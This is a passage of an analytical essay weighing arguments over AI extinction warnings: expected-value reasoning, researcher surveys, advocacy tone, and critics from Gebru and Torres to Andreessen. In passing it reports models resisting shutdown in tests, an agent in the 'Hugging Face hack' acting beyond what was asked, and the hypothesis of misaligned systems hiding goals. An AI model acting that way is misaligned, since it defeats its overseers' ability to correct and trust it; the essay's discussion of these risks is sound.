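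The sum includes only people alive now, so the case for attention doesn't depend on longtermism. It doesn't require much altruism either, because a 1% chance of dying is about the same as an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road crash, and most people think road safety is worth some public money.

Justifying a particular policy, however, also requires an estimate of how much of the risk it would remove. Suppose a $10 billion programme of testing and enforcement cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. It would save 8 million lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, and American regulators often approve rules that cost millions of dollars per death prevented. But if the programme did nothing to reduce the risk, the money would be wasted however great the danger, and if it let less careful companies take the lead, it would increase the expected number of deaths.

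Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with a steady population of 8 billion and lives of 80 years. About 100 million people would be born each year, or 100 trillion in total. A 1% chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of a trillion lives, 12,500 times the figure for people alive today. Some philosophers reject this step because they don't think failing to create a person harms anyone.

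The step also changes which disasters matter most. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. If only living people count, the two are almost equally bad, since one kills 7.92 billion people and the other 8 billion. If future people count, the second is far worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild. Longtermists therefore have a reason to worry about extinction that other people lack.

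Whether future people count also affects how long one should be willing to wait for AI's benefits. Around 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. If only living people count, a year's delay is worth it when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, and a ten-year delay when it lowers it by more than 0.75 points. A 1% risk therefore easily justifies attention, but it justifies a ten-year ban only if the ban would remove most of that risk. If 100 trillion future people also count, even a minuscule reduction justifies waiting ten years.

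### Can tiny probabilities justify anything?

Critics object that one can defend almost any policy this way. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. The man is almost certain that this is a lie. But the stranger can always promise more lives, and if the man multiplies that number by the tiny chance that the promise is true, at some point he will conclude that he should hand over his wallet. That conclusion is clearly wrong, and the argument about AI may be wrong for the same reason.

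I think the right response is to separate the two versions of the argument.

 

The objection does count against the longtermist version when the probabilities are tiny. With 100 trillion future people at stake, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction would save 100,000 lives in expectation, and nobody can tell such a project from a worthless one. A 1% risk is different, because many people insure their homes against fires less likely than that in a given year, and no regulator would let an airline fly if one flight in a hundred crashed.

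A critic can still say that the danger may be large but any one letter or donation is very unlikely to avert it. That is true of most individual actions, including voting, but much less true of government regulation of the handful of companies able to build these systems. The objection that somebody made up the 1% is harder to answer. AI has never caused an extinction, so advocates have no past cases on which to base the number and have to rely on the judgement of people who know the technology.

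### What AI researchers say when asked

The best-documented survey of those people is now old, dating from 2023. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The version with a 100-year limit had the same median and a slightly lower mean.

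The remaining version asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and its median answer was 10%. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

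Wording can matter far more than that. In another 2023 study, some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than the other respondents'. AI Impacts replies that it knows of only one study with this result, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

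Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents to attract a wide range of people. The strongest evidence against the suspicion is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The headline result therefore did not come from safety campaigners, although it did come partly from people who had hardly considered the question.

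Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in AI Impacts' survey because of how it worded its questions. AI Impacts concedes that the question combines extinction with disempowerment, and that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. So it would be a mistake to treat 5% of 8 billion people as the expected number of deaths.

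A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and got a very different result. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes, "Our survey suggests not". Only 3% raised existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). AI Impacts notes that the UCL survey had a response rate of 4%. Even with a perfect sample, the two results could both be true. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well name misinformation as her biggest worry because she expects misinformation to happen.

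Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were overstated. Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may resist. Those who saw it as a tool knew less about AI safety research, and 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence. Field suggests explaining the concepts better, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about the subject have more reason to read about it.

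Most newer surveys are not about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. However, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single hurricane can cause. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could favour that policy for many reasons besides extinction.

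Self-selected audiences give much higher figures. People who came to a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before it began, in response to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Researchers have also put the original question to 241 language models, whose answers came to about 10% (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The models learned from human writing, including writing about this debate, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

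### Scientists without ties to effective altruism

Advocates also point to scientists whose concern effective altruism can't easily explain. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has spoken of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". In September 2026 he and Geoffrey Hinton were among 22 researchers who warned that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. The Korean news report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) describes their evidence. At Anthropic, the share of research and development tasks that AI completed with people only supervising rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The researchers wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research, and regulators to station inspectors inside the companies.

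Concern has also spread beyond AI research. That same month, mathematicians expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development, and Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported the call for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to act. Most of the American national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate in pursuing global AI leadership. FLI supported the survey, so it is not wholly independent of the campaigners.

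These scientists agree that the danger deserves attention but disagree about how large it is. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Understanding neural networks also doesn't make someone good at predicting what governments and companies will do with them. AI Impacts itself calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable. A non-expert can reasonably conclude that the question is serious, but gets little help in deciding whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

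### Political pressure before a disaster

Safety laws often follow deaths. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. Advocates of public warnings say that this pattern would be fatal with AI, because nobody would be left to pass a law after an extinction. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) makes a less extreme version of the argument, that failures which are manageable now may become intolerable once AI systems run critical infrastructure or defence, or develop their successors.

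Companies are unlikely to solve this alone, since each fears that its rivals would carry on, and some now ask for outside pressure. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in July 2026 that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, Axios reported. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act". But in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury answered "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. When a reporter asked President Trump about extinction that September, he said that he had no concerns about it and worried about failing to win at AI. If officials don't share the companies' stated fears, voters may be the only people who can change their minds, and they can't do that unless they have heard the warning.

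Opponents of early rules say such rules would sacrifice medical and economic benefits and help China. They also point out that it's hard to write good rules for systems that don't exist yet. Advocates can answer that governments could begin with powers to inspect and pause, which don't depend on knowing exactly how a future system will fail.

### The dispute between blunt and cautious advocates

People who agree that the public should hear the warning disagree about how to word it and which policies to ask for. Yudkowsky's institute MIRI and the pause campaigns favour blunt statements and a ban on building superintelligence. Other advocates prefer to give probabilities, admit doubt and ask for rules that governments might pass soon.

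The first argument for blunt warnings is that they are more honest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dan Hendrycks, who organised the carefully moderate one-sentence statement of 2023, as putting the chance of doom above 80%. Readers could not have guessed this from the statement. Someone who expects most people to die but speaks only of a "priority" misleads listeners about what he thinks, and they may then choose remedies that are far too weak. Mild language also makes it easier for companies to endorse a warning and carry on as before.

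Blunt advocates also doubt that gradual rules can work. If, as they suppose, a misaligned system would hide its goals until it can win, regulators won't get a series of small accidents to learn from. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore argues that avoiding extinction would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. On this view, a company deserves no special credit for warning about the race while taking part in it. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a September essay for a deliberately controlled pace of progress.

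Cautious advocates can also appeal to honesty. Estimates of the risk run from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and a person who thinks the chance is 10% would mislead people by telling them that everyone will die. If a confident prediction fails, the public may ignore the next warning even if it is better founded. Moderate requests can attract people who would never sign a call for a ban, including staff at AI companies. Rules on testing and reporting may give governments the expertise they'd need to enforce stricter rules later.

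People can warn bluntly of the danger without supporting a ban, and some take intermediate positions. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare. Hubinger's statement was as blunt as any campaigner's, but he attached a probability to it and was still working at Anthropic when he made it.

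Much of the dispute over policy stems from disagreement about how likely extinction is. For someone who puts the chance at about 95%, as Eliezer Yudkowsky does, almost any delay is justified if it has a decent chance of working. For someone who puts it at 1% and counts only people now alive, a ten-year ban is justified, by the earlier calculation, only if it removes at least three quarters of the danger, and it is reasonable to doubt that it would. The choice of tone also depends on how audiences react to frightening claims.

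## The case that extinction talk serves AI companies

Some of the fiercest critics of extinction warnings want governments to regulate AI companies much more strictly. The best known are Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist. In 2021 they and their co-authors published a paper on the harms of large language models. They called the models "stochastic parrots" because, in their view, they string words together by probability without understanding them. When FLI cited the paper in its 2023 pause letter, the listed authors replied within days.

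In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including ways to identify synthetic media, which they had already proposed in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They accused FLI of worrying about "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for what their products generate. The reply was a little unfair to FLI, which had asked about propaganda and lost jobs, though mostly as things that might happen later.

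Other critics share much of this view. Émile Torres, a philosopher, spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, has long argued that the danger lies in the power a few companies hold over data and computing. These critics make at least four different arguments, though people often reduce them all to the claim that extinction talk is marketing. Each argument needs different evidence, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

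### Four ways the warning could help a company

The simplest argument is that the warning works as advertising, because a system powerful enough to take over the world could presumably also do ordinary office work. Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI asked companies to stop training anything more powerful, and Bender complained that language like FLI's helped the people building these systems to sell them. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly argues that describing software in human terms creates the false beliefs that hype depends on and discourages people from looking closely at the product. FLI had nothing to sell, and a pause would have delayed OpenAI's next model, but even a reader who ignored the request could come away thinking that GPT-4 was nearly a mind.

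The warning may also make company heads look like the natural people to advise governments. If only a few companies can build the dangerous systems, officials will want to hear from those companies. For example, Rishi Sunak met three company heads at Downing Street in May 2023. Goudarzi (2023), reporting the statement for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, attributed it to "industry professionals" and named Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis before Geoffrey Hinton. Gebru and Bender would rather governments heard from migrants who face automated border checks, artists whose work companies have taken, and the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems.

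Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes the same complaint with an analogy. In it, officials sideline aviation experts when consumer drones arrive, and funders instead pay bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The bloggers go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff, and the companies offer to prevent the dog apocalypse by forming something like a cartel. The analogy raises a fair question about who counts as an expert, but it assumes the answer to the main dispute. Companies openly say that they are trying to build superhuman AI, while nobody is spending billions of dollars on making dogs more intelligent.

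Meetings between officials and company heads are also, on their own, weak evidence for the critics' argument. A government that cared only about biased hiring software would still need to talk to the people who make it. The argument is stronger when officials let company heads define the problem as well as explain the technology.

The most common argument is that ministers, journalists and funders have limited time, and that attending to extinction leaves them less of it for present harms such as wrongful arrests after a faulty face match. In June 2023 the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton's warnings by asking people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that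 experts had been warning about AI's present risks for many years.

Gebru's criticism is partly personal. She says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models, though Google said she had resigned. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled that when CNN later asked Hinton about those concerns, he treated them as minuscule compared with his own. She thinks billionaires find this ranking of problems convenient. California had sued Elon Musk's car company, Tesla, over alleged racial discrimination at its factory. Under an ideology in which Musk should save all of humanity, she argues, he should not worry about "this little concern".

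Kamala Harris challenged the priority given to extinction at the time of the Bletchley summit. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, takes her to be asking whose safety counts, and shows that the answer affects the law. The White House's 2022 blueprint for AI rights treated discrimination as a safety problem. A California bill of 2024 dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other.

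The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, who have both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought Nature's editorial was irresponsible. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) say it is absurd to think that people can't worry about two things at once. They compare AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, but its engineers put the chance nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price and Connelly suggest a limit closer to that of commercial flying, which they put at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. They conclude that Nature's editors couldn't possibly have known enough to dismiss the risk.

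That is a good answer to the charge of "fearmongering" but a weaker one to the argument about attention, because people who can worry about two things may not, and a parliament can't pass every bill at once. Researchers have tested the argument about attention experimentally, but Nature's editors, Price and Connelly all relied on intuition.

Finally, extinction talk may shift blame from companies to machines. FLI wrote about the economic and political disruptions "that AI will cause". Gebru and her co-authors replied that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". If a publisher replaces its illustrators with an image generator, that is the publisher's decision, and another company decided to train the generator on artists' work. Gebru also mentioned the Kenyan workers who filtered ChatGPT's outputs under conditions that companies had chosen. One of them said he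 lost his family because of the mental state that five months of the job had left him in. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were announcing a large team to control superintelligence.

Not every extinction warning shifts blame away from AI companies. Jacob Coxon blamed them when he left Anthropic. The criticism applies better to claims that no company can leave the AI race. The AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter on pacing AI said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. Gebru and Bender had rejected that kind of explanation three years earlier, writing that the race was "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". Both accounts contain some truth. A company that slowed down might well lose customers to its rivals, but managers who decide not to slow down for that reason are still choosing to put keeping customers first.

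### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for a habit he saw among critics of technology. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises it as criticism that "both needs and feeds on hype". Such a critic repeats the seller's claims about a product to a new audience, but adds that the results will be terrible. Vice introduced a podcast with Vinsel by joking that people say AI could ruin us all "when they're selling something".

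Emotion recognition software shows how a warning can repeat a company's sales pitch. Companies say the software can read people's feelings from their faces, but scientists have found little evidence that it reliably does. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes how the US senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. He meant this as a warning, but manufacturers were selling the software on the same claim. A law based on his fear might ban the police from using the software but still let employers use it, since he had implied that it worked. Someone who thought it didn't work would have objected to both uses. Innocent people can suffer when the software misreads them, and these errors are overlooked when everyone assumes it is accurate.

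Vinsel's idea therefore applies only when a critic repeats a seller's claim and that claim is inflated. The second condition needs checking in each case, because a person who repeats an accurate claim about a dangerous product is giving an accurate warning. For example, gun control campaigners are not engaging in criti-hype when they agree with gun makers that guns can kill people.

Plenty of AI products do fail the check. Many systems that public agencies call intelligent are simple sets of rules written by hand. It was also easier to dismiss extinction warnings as hype in 2023, when chatbots often failed at basic arithmetic, than it is now. People who say AI models can do dangerous things nobody asked for can now cite the Hugging Face hack. The hack doesn't show that a later model will kill everyone, and campaigners can still exaggerate what today's models do, but "this is only hype" is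 no longer a good reply to the whole argument.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres also try to explain why so many people in AI came to think about it in terms of salvation and extinction. In 2023 they proposed the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- Transhumanism, whose supporters want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which became prominent in the early 1990s
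- Singularitarianism, the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence
- Cosmism, which in its modern form is a hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe
- Rationalism, meaning the rationalist community around Yudkowsky
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym to save space. While writing a paper together, they kept having to list each person's connections. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, expects the singularity, knows the leading modern cosmist, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

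They argue that the shared ancestor is eugenics, the project of improving humanity by breeding or altering people. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing people directly, and Torres calls what followed a second wave of eugenics. Transhumanism connects the two periods. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Modern transhumanists say that each person should be free to choose, but Torres thinks such a programme would restrict freedom in practice.

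Gebru and Torres use this history to explain why people in AI treat building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, as an obvious goal. In the abstract of their 2024 paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific job but can't properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. They think the field pursues AGI anyway because it inherited the eugenicists' dream of creating superior beings. Torres says that people who fear AGI and people who want it sooner share the same vision of a digital humanity spreading through space, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

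Both groups treat AGI as the most important thing anyone could build, which is useful to a company raising money to build it. Gebru calls this a "secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations". Torres adds that longtermists estimate there could be 10<sup>58</sup> future people, and that the 1.3 billion people now in severe poverty count for little by comparison.

Gebru's favourite example is Musk, who she thinks has been perfectly consistent. He warned of disaster after Google bought DeepMind, and then helped to found OpenAI. He signed the pause letter while Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI, and then announced another company, xAI. Gebru says he announced it the next day, but he did so that July. The pattern still suggests that he may want to control AGI himself, though he may also fear it and trust nobody else to build it.

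### Whether ancestry counts against an idea

The main objection to the TESCREAL thesis is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Early eugenicists developed several of the standard methods of statistics, and a scientist who uses them today isn't making a mistake. Similarly, whether a system more capable than people would resist being switched off doesn't depend on what Huxley believed.

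Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, says that Torres's recent academic work uses the word "eugenics" to make opponents sound reprehensible from the start, without explaining what is wrong with their arguments. Vilaça has a personal stake, because Torres, while objecting to "digital eugenics", cited a paper he co-wrote on whether humanity should try to leave artificial successors if its extinction were certain. Vilaça replies that he never proposed to do away with biological humans. He also accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of some members of a group is true of the whole group.

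In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan concedes more. Brennan agrees that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen share assumptions that an outsider would find odd, such as that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but they have common assumptions much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in voting and free speech. People can share assumptions without sharing an ideology, though, and Brennan points out that many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who expected AI to kill everyone within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy.

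Gebru and Torres answer that the ancestry matters because the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI, as they write in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary on the website of DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. They argue that this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups, and to companies that use the language of safety to avoid accountability. Torres has collected examples of these attitudes, including leading longtermists who approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray, an author known for his claims about race and intelligence.

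This is a better argument than the genealogy alone, because it concerns people who are making decisions now. If the people ranking the dangers care less about some victims than others, that is a good reason to distrust their ranking. But the argument needs evidence about those people, and quotations from some of them can't show how common the attitudes are. It would also help to compare companies with and without links to these movements, since companies that aren't trying to build AGI also produce biased software. And even if the argument succeeded completely, the risk of extinction would be the same. Gebru and Torres's point about testing AGI doesn't depend on the history, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it.

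Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are difficult cases for the thesis, because Gebru accepts that neither came from these movements. She suggests that Hinton is connected to the movements through his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, and says that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of FLI. She may be right, but Bengio's change of mind is just as compatible with Tegmark having had a good argument.

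Torres's writing has since become harsher. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls EA "a dangerous cult" and describes Anthropic as "basically an EA organization". Torres predicts that the company's stock market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. If that is right, some of the people who warn about AI will have more money to spend when an AI company does well, an interest readers should know about. Much of the essay, though, is about Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud and the luxuries that EA's leaders enjoyed while presenting themselves as modest. This gives readers reason to doubt the leaders' judgement or candour, but very little evidence about whether extinction warnings help Anthropic sell AI.

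### AlgorithmWatch's objection

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, rejected the extinction framing in September 2025 without dismissing long-term danger. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from very powerful systems, but reject superintelligence as the idea around which governments organise everything else.

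These critics have three main objections. The first is that talk of superintelligence presents one possible future as inevitable, so the public debates how to align the machine and stops asking whether anyone should build it, or on what conditions. The second is that a formula designed for measured odds, like those of a coin toss, gives experts' guesses a false precision. The third is that the calculations only appear neutral. It is easy to include extinction as a very large number of deaths but hard to include dignity or justice, so the method favours people who think that morality is about totals.

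AlgorithmWatch also answers Price and Connelly's point that people can worry about two things at once. Loi and colleagues agree that they can in principle, and that work on present harms could even help with future ones. They suggest a route to catastrophe that longtermists tend to neglect, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and nobody can then deal with an existential threat. But they argue that if one side counts trillions of future people, its concern will always outweigh the other's. This is a strong objection to longtermists who accept whatever that arithmetic implies, but a much weaker one to people who worry about those alive today.

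Their argument about companies leaves out the possibility that governments believe the warning and act on it. They write that extinction is a convenient risk for a business to discuss because it doesn't threaten profits. If AI stays under control, the company keeps making money, and if it doesn't, everyone is dead and profits no longer matter. But a ban on superintelligence would cost the leading companies far more than most rules on bias or transparency. The warning is financially safe for a company only as long as nobody does much about it, which may be a reasonable bet for an executive to make.

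AlgorithmWatch would prefer governments to assess how particular systems affect people's rights and to give those people a say. It has tested chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation, for example, and found that they didn't effectively cover regional candidates in Germany and Switzerland. Such work finds faults that somebody can fix this year. It is less clear that this work would catch a system that behaves well in every test and fails later, which is what most worries people like Yudkowsky.

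### What "companies benefit" would prove

The claim that extinction talk serves AI companies needs care, because people use it to mean at least three different things. Burglar alarm companies, for comparison, benefit from news reports about burglaries, but that doesn't show that they write the reports, that the reporters are lying or that burglaries are rare. If an alarm company paid for the reports, readers would have a good reason to check them, but they would still need to look at the crime figures to find out whether the reports were accurate.

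The weakest version of the argument is that the warning leaves AI companies better off, whoever makes it and however sincerely. Margaret Mitchell, another of the stochastic parrots authors, came close to this in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that FLI's account of AI "benefits the supporters of FLI". To prove it, critics would have to show that the companies gained more in customers, investment and influence than they lost through frightened users, stricter laws and staff who resigned. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists whether companies gain among the basic points on which people concerned about AI disagree.

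A stronger version is that companies spread the warning because it helps them. This is a claim about motive, so the best evidence would be internal documents or testimony from staff. A pattern of behaviour would also count, such as an executive speaking about extinction in public while his company lobbied against specific safety rules. The pause letter shows how hard it can be to judge motives from outside. Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, Musk signed the letter, and a pause would have held back OpenAI while he prepared a rival. But FLI had been working on this kind of risk for years, and thousands of people with no stake in xAI signed too. Musk could have supported the letter for selfish reasons even if other people wrote it in good faith.

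The strongest version of the case is that the people who warn of extinction don't believe the warning. Proving that would take private statements that contradict their public ones, or conduct that makes no sense for someone who is afraid. The evidence suggests that the warning is generally sincere. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* eight years before ChatGPT was released, Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and Yudkowsky wants to shut the industry down. Company heads are harder to judge, because signing the 2023 statement required no sacrifice and they kept building AI. Some of them may be exaggerating, but that wouldn't mean other people who give the warning, such as Hinton, are too.

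Price and Connelly say that institutions should ignore attacks on the motives of people who warn of danger, unless those motives affect how credible the advice is. Company executives' motives clearly do. An executive who says that AI is dangerous and that only careful companies like his should build it has an obvious financial interest in the second claim. A government can take the danger seriously and still get its advice on licensing from someone else.

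The critics' argument doesn't depend on the charge of insincerity, which fits badly with some of what they say. Gebru calls the movement a religion and Torres calls it a cult, and people in religions and cults usually believe what they preach. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics think wealthy, well-educated people focus on extinction because biased policing and automated benefit cuts are unlikely ever to affect them, so a disaster that kills everyone is the main AI harm they can imagine suffering. This explanation also assumes sincerity. Such people could help AI companies in all four of the ways the critics describe and still be sincerely terrified of what the companies are building.

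## The case that a funded movement is spreading needless fear

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster with few restrictions, also suspect that extinction warnings serve somebody's interests, but the harm they expect is too much regulation. They argue that a few rich donors and the researchers they pay have frightened the public about a danger nobody has demonstrated, and that the resulting rules would cause deaths, slow growth and help China overtake the United States. Investors and engineers made this case in 2023, and by September 2026 the US president was making a blunter version of it.

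### Andreessen and Ng in 2023

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out most of the argument in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay he published a week after the one-sentence extinction statement. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink ruined lives, while bootleggers supported it because they could sell more illegal whisky. Andreessen thought AI regulation had attracted both kinds of supporter. The Baptists sincerely feared AI, although he added that some of them were "paid to be doomers". The bootleggers were company heads who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups. This is a better argument than saying that everyone who warns about AI is lying, because bootleggers need sincere Baptists to win support for a ban that few voters would otherwise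 back.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, worried most about harm to open-source models, which anyone can download and change. He told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source software. Licensing rules could hurt open-source developers badly, since they can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. Geoffrey Hinton replied that Ng's theory didn't fit his own case, because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. That was a fair defence of himself, but it isn't evidence about what the companies' lobbyists were doing.

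Andreessen and Ng had a financial reason to dislike regulation, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Ng runs a fund that creates them. The company heads they criticised also had a reason to favour some regulation.

### Forecasts that are hard to refute

Andreessen's most serious objection was that the warning isn't scientific. He asked what would prove it false, and how anyone would know that AI was entering a danger zone. If AI does nothing terrible this year, a believer can say the dangerous system will come next year. If a model behaves well in tests, the believer can say it is hiding its goals. A government can't test a forecast that fits every possible result. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank in Washington, similarly argued that proposals to ban superintelligence "rest on speculation, not evidence". It wants governments to monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems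 instead.

Past forecasts of doom don't inspire confidence either. A columnist in The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* points out that elites have panicked about new technologies from the printing press to television, and cites Al Gore's warning that Arctic summer ice might be gone by 2014. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* attributes such panics to companies and commentators, who keep telling frightening stories because they attract larger audiences than happy ones. This is plausible, but it makes the donors less important, because alarm could spread this way without anybody funding it.

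The objection works well against the claim that AI will kill everyone some day, but less well against claims with dates, such as Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade, or claims about what will happen along the way. People who feared AI predicted for years that capable systems would resist shutdown if it stopped them from reaching a goal, and some models have since done so in tests. This is the sort of intermediate evidence Andreessen asked for, though it doesn't confirm that a later system will kill everyone. The long record of failed doomsday predictions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

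Cal Newport, a computer scientist who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, blames the Hugging Face hack on OpenAI's recklessness and sees nothing very mysterious in what the software did. He says OpenAI took an ordinary kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many copies in a poorly contained environment. He may be right, but that would still give governments a good reason to regulate reckless companies.

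### What a delay would cost

In 2023, reporters in the White House briefing room laughed at Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction. A City Journal contributor who was optimistic about AI worried instead that such warnings might persuade governments to halt it.

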